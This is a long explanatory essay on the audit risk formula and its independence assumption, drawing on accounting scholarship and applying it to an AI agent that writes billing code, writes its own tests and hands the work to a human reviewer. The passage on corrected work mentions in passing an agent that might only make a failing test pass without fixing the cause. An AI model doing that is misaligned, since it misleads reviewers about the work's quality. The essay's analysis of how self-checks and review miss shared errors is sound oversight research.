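# Correlated errors and the audit risk model: why multiplying risks understates them when an AI agent checks its own work

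## The audit risk formula and what multiplication assumes

The audit risk model is a formula for the probability that a company's accounts contain an undetected serious error when an auditor approves them. An auditor is an outside accountant who examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. She cannot check every transaction, so there is always some chance that she will approve bad accounts. The model calculates this chance, called the audit risk, by multiplying the probabilities that an error arises, that the company's own controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too.

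The same arithmetic can be applied to an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor. The agent can make an error, check its own work and hand the result to a reviewer. Multiplying the probabilities that the agent makes an error, that its checks miss it and that the reviewer misses it would then estimate the chance that the error remains in accepted work. But the agent often writes the checks as well as the work, so one misunderstanding can both cause an error and keep the checks from catching it. Whether multiplying still gives the right answer depends on exactly what each probability measures.

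### The three risks and the formula

Audit risk concerns only material errors. An error is material if it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. This usual test comes from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules. It appears in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, which applied to auditors of American public companies until 2010. A sum that matters in a small firm's accounts may be trivial in a large one's, but even a minor illegal payment is material if it could lead to a large liability. More generally, an error in any kind of work is material if it would change what a user of the work decides.

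Inherent risk (IR) is the probability that the work contains a material error before any check. It is higher for complex calculations than for simple ones, and higher for cash than for coal, because cash is more likely to be stolen.

Control risk (CR) is the probability that the producer's own checks miss an error that exists. In a company, these checks are its internal controls, such as a rule that a second employee must approve each payment. An auditor who believes the controls would stop about half of material errors puts control risk at 50 percent.

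Detection risk (DR) is the probability that the outside reviewer misses an error that exists and has passed the earlier checks. An auditor can miss an error because she examined only a sample of transactions and the error lay outside it. She can also examine the faulty document and fail to recognise the fault, or choose a procedure that could never have revealed it. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's current standard on audit sampling, gives the example of asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books, which will not reveal debts that the company never recorded.

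Audit risk (AR) is the probability that a material error occurs and survives every check:

AR = IR × CR × DR

In practice auditors mostly use the formula backwards. Inherent risk and control risk belong to the client, and the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk she can change, by examining more transactions or by examining them better. So she decides how much audit risk she will tolerate and solves for the detection risk that she can afford:

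DR = AR / (IR × CR)

If an auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5 percent, assumes the worst about inherent risk (IR = 1) and puts control risk at 50 percent, her own procedures may miss at most 10 percent of the material errors that get past the controls. If the controls were worthless, that limit would fall to 5 percent and she would need a larger sample. The lower she rates inherent and control risk, the less she has to check, so underestimating either one leads her to check too little.

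### A worked case

Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, worked through a case with four factors instead of three. He split detection risk according to the two kinds of work that auditors do. In analytical review the auditor compares the accounts with what she would expect, for instance this year's profit margin with last year's. In tests of detail she examines individual transactions and balances. Leslie put inherent risk at 0.25, control risk at 0.30, the risk that analytical review misses the error at 0.40 and the risk that tests of detail miss it at 0.25:

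0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.0075

In 7,500 out of 10,000 audits like this one, no material error arises. The client's controls catch the error in 1,750 of the other 2,500, which leaves 750. Analytical review finds 450 of those and leaves 300. Tests of detail find 225, and in the last 75 the auditor approves accounts with a material error in them. Overall detection risk is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, since the auditor missed 75 of the 750 errors that reached her.

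If the auditor will accept an audit risk of 3 percent, the planning form lets her skip the tests of detail altogether, because the first three factors already multiply to 0.03. Leslie thought this unjustified because any such product is a share of all audits, including those in which somebody found an error along the way. Here, the 0.0075 is a share of all 10,000 audits. But an auditor who is about to sign knows that every check has come up clean. Only 7,575 of the audits reach that point, 7,500 without an error and 75 with a hidden one. The posterior risk, the probability that accepted work contains a material error given that every check passed, is therefore 75 out of 7,575, or 0.0099.

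Here the gap hardly matters. But when Leslie raised inherent risk to 0.75 and left the other factors alone, the product was 0.0225 and the posterior risk was 0.0826, more than three and a half times as much. The gap would exist even if the checks were independent and every factor were exactly right, because the two figures are different probabilities.

### The formula in the American standards

The formula is older than the three-factor version. Leslie traced it to Statement on Auditing Procedure No. 54 (SAP 54). According to Wikipedia's *Statements on Auditing Procedure*, SAP 54 was the last in a series that ran from 1939 to 1972. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) then combined the series into its first Statement on Auditing Standards. Roberts (1980), in *Controlling Audit Risks*, still referred readers to an audit risk formula in section 320B of the AICPA's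 standards.

SAS 39, included in the AICPA's *Statements on Auditing Standards* (1981), replaced that section. Its formula had factors for internal control, analytical review and tests of detail, but none for inherent risk. In a footnote, the AICPA explained that inherent risk was difficult and potentially costly to quantify, so the model "conservatively" set it at one, although experience showed it was much lower. With Leslie's figures, the audit risk is then 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.03, four times the result with inherent risk included. SAS 47, which applied to accounting periods beginning after June 30, 1984, made inherent risk a separate factor. Auditors could still set it at the maximum if they thought assessing it was not worth the effort.

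The PCAOB is cautious about multiplying the risks in its current standards. *AS 1101* describes audit risk as "a function of" detection risk and the risk of material misstatement, which consists of inherent and control risk. It does not multiply these risks or mention statistical independence. The multiplication still appears in an appendix to the sampling standard, as AR = IR × CR × AP × TD, where AP stands for analytical procedures and other relevant tests and TD for tests of detail. The PCAOB warns there that the model is not meant as a complete mathematical formula, but adds that some auditors find it useful for planning.

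Two paragraphs later, the same appendix uses the phrase "these independent risks", which also appears in the older text, the PCAOB's *Audit Sampling*. The phrase fits poorly with the definitions just above it. AP is the risk that analytical procedures fail to detect a misstatement, *given* that it has occurred and that internal control has not detected it. TD is conditional on the misstatement having occurred and on neither internal control nor the analytical procedures having detected it. An auditor who used the numbers as defined would not need the risks to be independent. Accounting scholars have disputed whether they are independent since the 1980s.

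### When the product is exact

Write E for "the work contains a material error", C for "the producer's controls miss it" and R for "the reviewer misses it". Audit risk is the probability that all three happen. The chain rule of probability gives

P(E and C and R) = P(E) × P(C given E) × P(R given E and C)

This holds whether or not the events have anything to do with each other. It follows from the definition of a conditional probability as a share of a share, and Leslie's counts make it visible. P(E) is 2,500 out of 10,000. P(C given E) is 750 out of 2,500, because only the audits with an error count. P(R given E and C) is 75 out of 750. Multiply the three fractions, and the 2,500 and the 750 cancel:

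(2,500 / 10,000) × (750 / 2,500) × (75 / 750) = 75 / 10,000

The product would be right whether the reviewer was very bad or unusually good at catching the errors that the controls miss, because the 75 out of 750 already reflects that ability.

The trouble is that hardly anyone has the 75 out of 750. What an auditor is more likely to have is a general idea of how often her procedures fail, from training exercises perhaps, or from past audits. That is a miss rate too, the share of existing errors that a check fails to catch, but over a different set of errors. It corresponds to P(R given E), the rate over all 2,500. To put it in the place of P(R given E and C) is to assume that the two are equal:

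P(R given E and C) = P(R given E)

Two events are statistically independent when knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The equation is this condition applied to cases where an error exists. It requires that the 750 errors that got past the controls be no harder for the reviewer to catch, on average, than all 2,500. If they are harder, the product is too low.

Control risk has a similar problem one step earlier. A control's miss rate only makes sense over some set of errors, and the formula needs the rate for the errors this client makes. Auditors usually have to infer that rate from other kinds of evidence. In one example in the sampling standard, an auditor examines 60 items, finds no departure from the prescribed control, and may conclude that the departure rate is acceptably low. That rate covers all items, whether or not they contain errors. The PCAOB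 notes that a departure leads to a misstatement only if both occur on the same transaction, and an auditor cannot tell from the overall departure rate how often that happens.

Auditors can avoid part of the assumption by assessing inherent and control risk together, and the older standard allowed "separate or combined assessments" of the two. A combined assessment is a direct estimate of how likely it is that an error exists and has got past the client's controls, 750 in 10,000 in Leslie's case, so it already accounts for any connection between the two risks. The estimate is only as good as the judgment behind it, and the reviewer's factor is still multiplied in separately.

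The word "independent" has another meaning in auditing. An independent auditor has no stake in the client. She does not own its shares or work for its managers, so she has no motive to overlook what she finds. Her errors can still be correlated with the client's. Suppose that the client values its inventory from an outdated price list and the auditor checks the valuation against the same list. Even if she is honest and has no tie to the company, she will miss the error for the same reason the company did. The PCAOB text of SAS 47 uses the word in a third sense when it describes inherent and control risk as existing "independently of the audit". This means that they exist whether or not anyone conducts an audit, and it does not imply that they are statistically independent of each other or of detection risk.

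### The same factors in an agent's coding task

Suppose a company asks an agent to write billing code that charges a fee on late invoices. The contract counts thirty days from the day the customer receives the invoice, but the agent counts from the day the company sends it, so some customers will pay fees they do not owe. The agent writes and runs tests for its code, rereads the code and reports that the task is complete. An engineer then reviews the change and accepts it.

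Inherent risk here is the probability that the agent's code contains a material error such as this one before any test or review. Control risk is the probability that the agent's own tests and self-review miss an error that exists. Detection risk is the probability that the engineer misses an error that the agent's checks also missed. Audit risk is the probability that the error occurs and remains in the accepted code. Each is a rate over a stated set of tasks. An agent may have a low inherent risk on small repairs and a high one on new features, so a figure measured on repairs is of little use for new features.

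The planning form also applies here. With Leslie's 0.25 for inherent risk and 0.30 for control risk, a team that wanted no more than one accepted error in 200 tasks would need a detection risk of 0.005 / 0.075, or about 0.067. The reviewer could then miss one in fifteen of the errors that got past the agent's tests. These numbers are illustrative. As in an audit, the miss rate must hold for the errors that reach the reviewer. If the team measured her miss rate by planting bugs in ordinary code, it does not yet know her miss rate on errors that survive the agent's own tests.

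The mapping is an analogy that the standards don't justify, and it is weakest for control risk. *AU Section 319*, an older PCAOB standard, describes internal control as a process carried out by a company's board, managers and other personnel. *AS 2110*, the PCAOB's current standard on assessing a client's risks, has auditors consider whether the board or its audit committee oversees the company's financial reporting. So a client's controls normally involve several people, and companies often separate duties so that whoever records a payment does not also approve it. An agent's tests may involve only the agent. The same model, in the same session and with the same reading of the contract, may write both the billing code and the test meant to catch mistakes in it. The term "control risk" fits only loosely the risk that such a test misses a mistake, and a figure borrowed from a company with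 real separation of duties would not belong in the formula.

Detection risk also differs, though less obviously. For the purposes of its formula, the PCAOB treats the risk that an auditor examines a faulty item and misses the fault as negligible, on the ground that firms control the quality of their audits. The remaining risk is mainly sampling risk, the chance that the sample doesn't represent the whole, which statisticians know how to calculate. An engineer who reads every line of an agent's change has no sampling risk. Her only detection risk is that she reads a faulty line and misses the fault, and sampling tables can't be used to calculate that.

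## Why accounting scholars say the three risks depend on each other

Much of the criticism of the formula goes back to *Analytical Approaches to Audit Risk*, a survey that Cushing and Loebbecke published in 1983. They argued that an auditor who multiplies the risks assumes that errors in the accounts have no significant causal connection with failures to catch them. They found three places where this assumption fails, each because of the client's control system. Prinsloo (2008) sets out their argument in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*.

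### How controls affect the other risks

The formula measures inherent risk before any controls apply, but controls also stop errors from happening. People take more care, and steal less, in a company with honest managers and regular checks. Cushing and Loebbecke therefore wanted to define inherent risk as "conditional upon the quality of the internal control system" (quoted in Leslie). They considered this the mathematically correct form of the model.

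The other two dependences concern the auditor's own procedures. In analytical review, she looks for unusual changes from one period to the next. This works only if last year's figures were right and nobody has adjusted this year's to look normal, and she can count on both only if the controls are good. If a warehouse manager overstates the stock by the same share every year, the comparison shows nothing unusual. Tests of detail also work better when the client's system produces reliable information.

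Weak controls can raise control risk and detection risk together. A miss rate that an auditor has learned from well-run clients will be too low for badly run ones, whose controls let the most errors through. Cushing and Loebbecke warned that an auditor who ignores this may accept far more risk than she intended. They advised auditors to rely on the model only where controls are good or excellent, and not to use it when a material error already seems likely.

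The American standard-setters tried to solve the first problem by redefining the risks. Their 1984 version of the model defines inherent risk as the risk of an error assuming there are no related controls, and control risk covers both prevention and detection. Libby, Artman and Willingham, in a 1985 paper that Prinsloo quotes, accepted that this made the two risks independent by definition but said that problems remained in assessing them. In principle, the definitions allow the two risks to be multiplied. If an error would arise in a quarter of cases without controls, and controls fail to prevent or catch 30 percent of those errors, then 7.5 percent of cases have an error that gets through. But to estimate the first figure, an auditor has to imagine the client without controls, which she has never observed.

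Waller (1993) traced the difficulty to when controls act. They may prevent an error before it occurs or detect and correct it afterwards, but the formula has a single control risk for both. An auditor who estimates how likely the controls are to catch an error that has already occurred leaves out prevention. When she assesses inherent risk, she already knows something about the client's controls and can't easily ignore it, so her assessment includes some of their preventive effect. Waller concluded that inherent risk times control risk, as auditors assess them, need not equal the probability that an error occurs and the client's controls fail to correct it.

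The mistake can make the product of the risks too high or too low. If an auditor assesses inherent risk as if there were no controls, and then credits the controls in control risk only for detecting errors, she leaves out the errors they prevent and the product is too high. If she assesses inherent risk with the controls in mind and then credits them again for prevention in control risk, the product is too low.

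### Leslie's answer: put prevention into the prior

Leslie thought that he, Teitlebaum and Anderson had already dealt with the problem in their 1979 book on sampling. They separated preventive controls, which make errors less likely to occur, from detective controls, which make errors more likely to be found. Leslie combined inherent risk and the preventive controls into a single figure, the prior probability of error, and left the detective controls as a separate factor. This follows the order of events that Waller later set out.

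He illustrated it with two firms. Firm A is a financial institution holding billions of dollars' worth of securities. Firm B makes steel-reinforced concrete supports for expressways, each weighing at least two tons. Firm A needs a vault, armed guards, a record of certificate numbers and a rule that whoever handles the securities does not also keep the books. If it left the certificates on tables in the general office, they would soon be stolen. Firm B would waste its money on a fence and attack dogs, because hardly anyone would steal a two-ton support.

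An auditor who uses Leslie's method asks how likely theft is, given both the asset and the protection around it. Firm A has high inherent risk and excellent preventive controls, so its prior probability of error is low. Firm B has no controls, but its prior is also low. If Firm B bought a fence and guard dogs, the auditor should give it almost no credit for them, because the risk was already close to zero.

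Which of the two firms has the higher inherent risk depends on what the auditor is checking. Anyone can look up the market price of a security, but Firm B has to value its concrete supports by converting lengths and diameters of German steel rod into pounds and then kilograms, applying a price in Deutsche marks, converting that into dollars, and adding freight and duty. Its inherent risk is therefore high for the value of the inventory, though low for its existence. An auditor who gave each firm one overall inherent risk would misjudge the risk for either existence or value.

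Leslie used the example to dispute what he called a myth, that inherent risk must be high whenever control risk is high. He thought that Cushing and Loebbecke's article led directly to this conclusion and that auditors who believed it would do far too much work at firms like Firm B. He pointed out that managers generally consider inherent risk before deciding how much to spend on prevention. If so, the riskiest assets will often have the strongest protection, and inherent risk and control risk may even be negatively correlated across companies.

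This is a good argument against a crude rule, but it doesn't refute Cushing and Loebbecke, who claimed that the probability of an error at a given client depends on that client's controls. Leslie's securities on the office tables are a very clear example of this. Firm B only shows that the effect can be very small.

Leslie's method has two limits. The first is that some controls are hard to classify. If Firm A can quickly detect that a certificate is missing and get it back, a dishonest employee may not bother to steal it, so the detective control has become a preventive one. Leslie wanted firms to set a rule for such cases so that staff would not pick whichever label was convenient. The second, more serious limit is that the combined prior covers only the link between inherent risk and prevention. Leslie still multiplied it by separate factors for detective controls, analytical review and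 tests of detail. If poor records make the auditor's comparisons unreliable, the prior does not account for that.

The distinction also applies to an agent's work, though this is an inference that Leslie did not make. A precise specification is preventive, since it makes the agent less likely to misread the task, while a test is detective. An agent's error rate on carefully specified tasks therefore already reflects some prevention, and it will understate the rate for tasks described in one vague sentence.

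### Kinney's case for a joint assessment

Leslie presented his paper at a symposium in 1984. In *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, Kinney (1984) agreed with most of it but doubted that auditors could assess the components separately at all. He used the gun checks at Kansas City International Airport to explain why.

An airport security worker can make a reasonable estimate of how likely it is that a departing plane has a gun on board. It is harder for her to say how many passengers would carry a gun if there were no checks, and how many of those the checks would catch. Kinney imagined her answering "How should I know?", since she has never observed passengers without the checks. She would also struggle to separate prevention from detection, because the X-ray machine both deters people from bringing guns and finds the guns they bring.

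Multiplying the two estimates might be wrong even if she could make them, because passengers decide what to carry partly based on the checks they expect. Without checks, different people would bring guns, perhaps with less effort to hide them. The miss rate she knows applies to the few who try to get a gun past an X-ray machine, not to the larger group who would carry one if nobody looked.

Kinney therefore preferred a joint assessment, in which the auditor estimates inherent and control risk together, as the standards allow. He had argued for this when the Auditing Standards Board, which writes the American standards, discussed SAS 47. With a joint assessment, the auditor doesn't have to imagine the client without controls or use a rule to combine the two risks.

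Kinney also worried that auditors would count inherent risk twice. He suspected that many practitioners had made up for its absence from SAS 39 by allowing for it in their figure for internal control. If they kept that figure under SAS 47 and multiplied it by a new inherent risk below one, they would lower their estimate of audit risk twice for the same reason.

With Leslie's numbers, counting inherent risk twice can make audit risk four times what the auditor intended. The probability that an error arises and gets past the controls is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Suppose an auditor uses 0.075 as her "internal control risk" and multiplies it by the inherent risk of 0.25, which gives 0.01875. If she wants an audit risk of 0.0075, she will conclude that her own procedures can miss 40 percent of the errors that reach her. To meet that target, they can miss only 10 percent. If they miss 40 percent, her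 audit risk is 0.075 × 0.40 = 0.03.

A software team could easily make the same mistake with an agent. If the team measures how often the agent hands over faulty code after running its own tests, that rate already includes the errors the tests missed. Multiplying the rate by a control risk for those tests would count the effect of the tests twice.

Combining inherent and control risk into one figure may hide useful information. Leslie, Teitlebaum and Anderson, in a passage that Prinsloo quotes, thought inherent risk worth considering separately because low inherent risk with poor controls may be less dangerous than high inherent risk with good ones. Two clients might both get a joint figure of 0.075, one because errors are rare and the other because a single good control stops most of them. If that control fails, many more errors will get through at the second client, but the joint figure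 doesn't show this difference. *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing* (Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen, 2008) also examined this possible loss of information, using workpapers from a large accounting firm. When Shailer, Wade and colleagues studied senior auditors in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland, a third of them assessed inherent and control risk jointly, and some of the others did not clearly distinguish the two.

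Kinney returned to the subject in 1989. Part of inherent risk, he argued, is beyond the reach of any control, because managers can override controls, employees can collude and people make slips. An auditor who knows only how well a control works on the errors it can reach will then put control risk too low. If the control misses 30 percent of those errors, and a fifth of all errors are out of its reach, its miss rate over all errors is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. (The numbers are illustrative.)

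### The product is not the posterior risk

Independence would not close the gap between the product and the posterior risk that Leslie's worked case revealed. In the older text of its sampling standard, the PCAOB describes audit risk as the risk of adverse events "occurring jointly", which is what the product measures. Leslie preferred to calculate

posterior risk = (IR × CR × DR) / (IR × CR × DR + 1 − IR)

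where IR stands for his combined prior. The top line is the share of audits with a hidden error, and the bottom line adds those in which there was never an error to find. With a prior of 0.75, these are 225 and 2,500 of every 10,000 audits.

The table shows the product and the posterior risk for several priors, using Leslie's miss rates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25. The last column includes one change that Kinney suggested. He calculated the first figure in that column, and the others use the same arithmetic.

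| Prior probability of error | Product | Posterior risk (Leslie) | Posterior risk if the client corrects what its controls catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.0099 | 0.0080 |
| 0.50 | 0.0150 | 0.0291 | 0.0173 |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0826 | 0.0282 |
| 0.90 | 0.0270 | 0.2126 | 0.0357 |
| 0.99 | 0.0297 | 0.7481 | 0.0405 |

In Leslie's column, the posterior risk approaches 1 as an error becomes more likely beforehand, which is correct under his assumptions. An auditor who is sure there is an error, and whose checks all find nothing, should conclude that the checks missed it. The product of the three risks, however, never exceeds 0.03, no matter how likely the error was to begin with.

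The posterior risks in the last column are much lower because they include audits that Leslie's formula drops, those in which the client's own controls caught an error. A client that catches an error will normally correct it and send the corrected accounts to the auditor, who may well approve them. Counting those audits as sound lowers the posterior risk for a prior of 0.75 from 0.0826 to 0.0282. Leaving them out caused most of the gap in Leslie's more striking example.

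If the client also corrects every error the auditor finds, and the auditor then approves the accounts, all 10,000 audits end in approval. The posterior risk is then 225 out of 10,000, which is exactly the product. Kinney made the same point in his 1989 paper. As Prinsloo reports it, the formula gives the achieved risk only if every initial rejection leads to error-free accounts and a clean opinion.

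Kinney and Aldersley disagreed about whether corrected accounts might still contain a material error. Kinney thought that an auditor who finds one error should trust the accounts less and look harder for others. Aldersley, who published a reply in the same year, left the possibility of a remaining material error out of his calculation. He reasoned that clients correct errors well below the size that matters to the auditor, so little of importance should remain. That may be true of a careful client. An AI agent also repairs what its tests catch and resubmits the work, but the risk that important errors remain depends on whether it fixed the cause or only made the failing test pass.

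Kinney warned in 1983 that an auditor who extends her sample after a bad result may end up with more risk than the formula indicates. Suppose a test passes faulty accounts 25 percent of the time, and whenever it rejects them, she draws a second sample and ignores the first. The faulty accounts now pass with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44.

Checks can also reject sound work, and this raises the posterior risk. Kinney supposed that analytical review raises a false alarm in 5 percent of sound accounts and that tests of detail do so in 10 percent. Of the 7,500 sound audits in Leslie's first case, about 6,412 then come through without an alarm. The 75 with a hidden error are a larger share of what remains, and the posterior risk rises from 0.0099 to 0.0116. With a prior of 0.75 it rises from 0.0826 to about 0.095. (Kinney's text prints 0.0116 for this case too, but that is a slip,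 since he also describes the increase as about 15 percent.)

Leslie found a larger effect of the same kind when he dropped another simplification. His formula allows only for accounts with no error or with an error just big enough to be material. Real accounts often have smaller, immaterial errors that can still turn up in a sample. When he spread the prior of 0.75 over a range of error sizes, the posterior risk rose from 0.083 to 0.246, because many accounts with immaterial errors failed the test and dropped out of the accepted group. The result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. With a prior of 0.25, one plausible shape gave a posterior risk of 0.043 and another gave 0.017. Kinney doubted that this refinement would change sample sizes much, and thought that the imprecision of auditors' judgments might outweigh its effect.

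In *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, Johnstone (1994) discussed another multiplicative model, AUP24. He wrote that the joint probability and the posterior risk are linked by Bayes' theorem but have no necessary correlation, so one can fall while the other rises. For example, a client with a prior of 0.9 and checks that together miss only 0.6 percent of errors has a lower product (0.0054) than the client in the first row of the table, but a higher posterior risk (0.051 by Leslie's formula).

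Johnstone also insisted that an auditor needs both of a test's error rates, the rate at which it passes faulty accounts and the rate at which it rejects sound ones. If a test passes 25 percent of faulty accounts and only 25 percent of sound ones, a pass leaves the posterior risk equal to the prior. The product of the three risks includes only the first rate, so an auditor who relied on it would not notice that the test was uninformative.

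The choice of formula affects how much work auditors do. To bring the risk down to 3 percent with a prior of 0.75, Leslie needed a sample 1.77 times as large as under SAS 39, while the product required one only 0.79 times as large. Kinney, who also allowed for false alarms, put the figure at 1.88. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) describes how professional bodies also chose differently, with the product becoming the usual model in the United States and Britain, and the posterior model becoming the usual one in Canada. Leslie and Kinney agreed that a high prior calls for a different approach. Leslie wanted the auditor to set out to find the error she expects, and to keep looking if her first sample is clean. Kinney thought she would probably stop testing whether the accounts were acceptable and start estimating how wrong they were.

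### What auditors do when they assess the risks

Researchers have also examined whether auditors treat the risks as independent when they assess real or invented clients. Haskins and Dirsmith collected 48 client attributes from interviews and the manuals of the eight largest accounting firms, then asked auditors how relevant each was to inherent risk and to control risk. Their paper *Control and inherent risk assessments in client engagements* (1995) examines how the two assessments overlap, and Prinsloo reports their conclusion that the assessments are interrelated in practice for many attributes. Auditors rated one of these, separation of duties, highly, although in the formula it should matter only to control risk.

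Waller examined the largest set of real assessments, about 5,000 assessments of inherent and control risk from the workpapers of 215 audits by KPMG Peat Marwick. They covered customers' debts, inventory and debts to suppliers. The auditors rated the risks separately for each assertion, meaning a particular claim in the accounts, such as that the inventory exists. Contrary to his expectation, Waller found no significant association between the two risks.

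This is weaker evidence for independence than it sounds. In most cases the auditors had simply set control risk at the maximum, probably because that cost less than testing the controls. A rating that hardly varies can't show much association with anything. The auditors also tended to rate every assertion about an account the same, even though the rate of detected errors differed significantly between assertions. Such ratings would hide differences like the one in Leslie's Firm B, where the inventory risk for existence is quite different from the risk for value.

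Two experiments published in 2000 avoided the problem by asking auditors to rate risks in written cases. Messier and Austen (2000, *Research Summary 2*) gave eight cases to 124 senior auditors and managers, varying four inherent risk factors and the results of control tests. Both kinds of factor affected the ratings of both inherent risk and control risk, and the two ratings were significantly and positively correlated. Messier and Austen took this to mean that auditors know about the dependence and allow for it.

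Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *The Audit Risk Model*, tested whether each risk assessment builds on the ones before it. For example, they predicted an auditor's control risk rating from the facts of the case, then added the auditor's earlier inherent risk rating and found that it explained something the facts did not. According to Prinsloo, control risk ratings varied with the earlier inherent risk ratings even when the results of the control tests stayed the same.

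The three researchers defend this behaviour with an example in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000). Firms A and B (not Leslie's) have identical controls, but firm A is inherently riskier. An auditor who looks only at the controls will assign both firms the same control risk. The researchers say she should assign firm A a higher control risk, because the same controls are more likely to let an error through where there are more errors.

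Control risk can differ between two firms even when the control misses 30 percent of errors at both, because the formula concerns whether the accounts contain any material error at all. Suppose that firm B has one such error and firm A has three, and that the control misses each with probability 0.30, independently of the others. At firm B an error gets through with probability 0.30. At firm A at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, so control risk is more than twice as high there. Similarly, an agent's tests would be more likely to miss at least one mistake in a task where it had made several.

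(Anyone who looks up the two studies should know that the Journal of Accountancy appears to have exchanged their titles. Each summary ends by referring to the title of the other paper.)

All of this evidence is about auditors' judgments. An auditor who rates inherent and control risk together may have understood a real connection between them, or she may have formed a general impression of the client that influenced both ratings. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because invented clients have no actual errors to miss. Waller had data on real errors and found that accounts with higher inherent risk ratings tended to have slightly more of them, but his records included only errors that the auditors had detected. Measuring how often an error that gets past the controls also gets past the auditor would require data on the errors that nobody caught.

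### The formula as a planning aid

Practitioners have a reasonable reply to much of this. Aldersley, whom Prinsloo quotes, thought a knowledgeable reader would recognise the problems of applying the formula and would not simply turn the words of SAS 47 into algebra and solve for the amount of testing. He did not want the standards to include formal corrections. Cushing and Loebbecke themselves suggested that auditors use the model only for planning. On this view, the model serves as a reminder that weaker controls call for more testing, and auditors use their judgment for the rest.

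There is some evidence that auditors rely on judgment here. Jiambalvo and Waller (1984) asked thirteen auditors from one large firm how much risk they would accept in their tests of detail. Some answered directly, and others first put numbers on the separate risks. The two groups gave similar answers, which seemed to have little to do with either the separate risks or the formula. When the researchers put the second group's numbers into the formula, it produced different results. In Daniel (1988), 33 audit managers assessed the debts that customers owed a real client. Multiplying their ratings of the separate risks gave an audit risk of about 1 percent, but their own estimate was about 5 percent.

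If the managers were allowing for dependence, we would expect a difference in that direction. But Daniel pointed out that 5 percent might be a maximum their firms suggested, or just the figure that appears most often in published examples. Few auditors were putting numbers on these risks anyway. Boritz, Gaber and Lemon reported in 1987 that 29 percent of practitioners in a 1976 survey had tried to quantify the risk of missing a material error, and that the share had not grown by 1984.

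Kinney criticized the formula but also defended its practical effect. He knew of no evidence that auditors who did without it took larger samples or did more thorough work. He had heard of a firm avoiding the formula because it led to samples that were too large, but never of one avoiding it because they were too small.

Leslie was not satisfied with the planning defence and wanted the same model to be used for planning the work and judging the result. An auditor who plans with the product uses it to decide how much to test, and if she then finds nothing, she assumes she has reached her target. The defence also requires an experienced person to assess each risk with the others in mind. Nobody does this when a team takes an agent's error rate and a reviewer's miss rate from separate sets of measurements and multiplies them.

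## How a shared cause makes the product too low

Some errors are much harder to catch than others. If the agent writing the billing code mistypes a variable name, almost any test will crash the program and reveal the mistake. But if the agent has misread when the contract's thirty days begin, its test will probably repeat the misreading and pass. This is a shared error, one whose cause also makes a check likely to miss it. The engineer may miss it too if she learns what the contract requires from the agent's summary.

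Average miss rates don't show these differences. A team may know that the agent's tests miss 10 percent of errors and the engineer misses 25 percent without knowing whether they miss the same errors.

### The covariance between two miss rates

Assume for simplicity that faulty work contains exactly one material error. A self-written check is a test, review or report by the agent that did the work. For each error the agent might make, let c be the probability that its self-written check misses the error, and d the probability that the reviewer misses it. For the mistyped name, c might be 0.01, and for the misread contract, it might be 0.95.

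Suppose first that the check and the reviewer work separately, so that both miss any given error with probability c × d. To get the audit risk, average this over the errors the agent actually makes, counting frequent errors more heavily than rare ones, and multiply by inherent risk:

AR = IR × mean of (c × d)

The mean of a product differs from the product of the means by the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is positive if the errors that the check tends to miss are also the ones that the reviewer tends to miss, and negative if each is good at catching what the other misses. So

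AR = IR × (mean c × mean d + covariance of c and d)

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, derived the part in brackets for two methods of finding faults in one program. Their paper is about software, not audits, so multiplying their result by inherent risk is an inference.

In this derivation, the failures of the check and the reviewer are correlated even though neither influences the other. An error that the check misses is probably a hard one, so the reviewer is more likely than usual to miss it too. Keeping the two separate therefore doesn't remove the correlation.

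The agent's check and the human review often aren't independent. A reviewer who reads that all tests passed may look less carefully. The formula can allow for this if d is the probability that she misses the error *after the check has passed it*. The mean of c × d is then still exact, by the chain rule. But d now depends on what the agent tells her, so a team that measured her miss rate without showing her the agent's report has not measured d.

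The formula shows two separate ways a team can go wrong. It can take a miss rate from the wrong errors, such as planted bugs. It can also leave out the covariance, which better averages don't fix.

Littlewood and colleagues found that the same algebra holds if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. This version would suit a team that cares mainly about harm to users, because a method can find many faults that rarely cause failures and still do little for reliability.

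### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent makes a material error in 20 percent of its tasks. On ordinary errors its check misses 10 percent and the reviewer misses 25 percent. Multiplying gives

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005

or one accepted error in 200 tasks. (Like Leslie's product, this is a share of all tasks and not a posterior risk.)

Now suppose that 30 percent of the agent's errors are shared, and that its check misses 95 percent of those. The check's average miss rate is then

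0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.355

If the reviewer still misses 25 percent of errors of both kinds, the risk is 0.20 × 0.355 × 0.25, or 0.0178. This is more than three times the first figure, and the whole increase comes from measuring the check on the wrong errors. The covariance is zero because d is the same for every error, so multiplying gives the right answer if the average for c is right.

But suppose the reviewer relies on the agent's report for what the task required, and therefore misses 60 percent of the shared errors. Her average miss rate is now 0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.60, which also happens to be 0.355. A team that had measured both averages correctly would multiply them and get 0.20 × 0.355 × 0.355 = 0.0252. Counting the errors in 10,000 tasks gives a higher figure:

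| | Ordinary errors | Shared errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Its check misses | 140 | 570 | 710 |
| The reviewer also misses | 35 | 342 | 377 |

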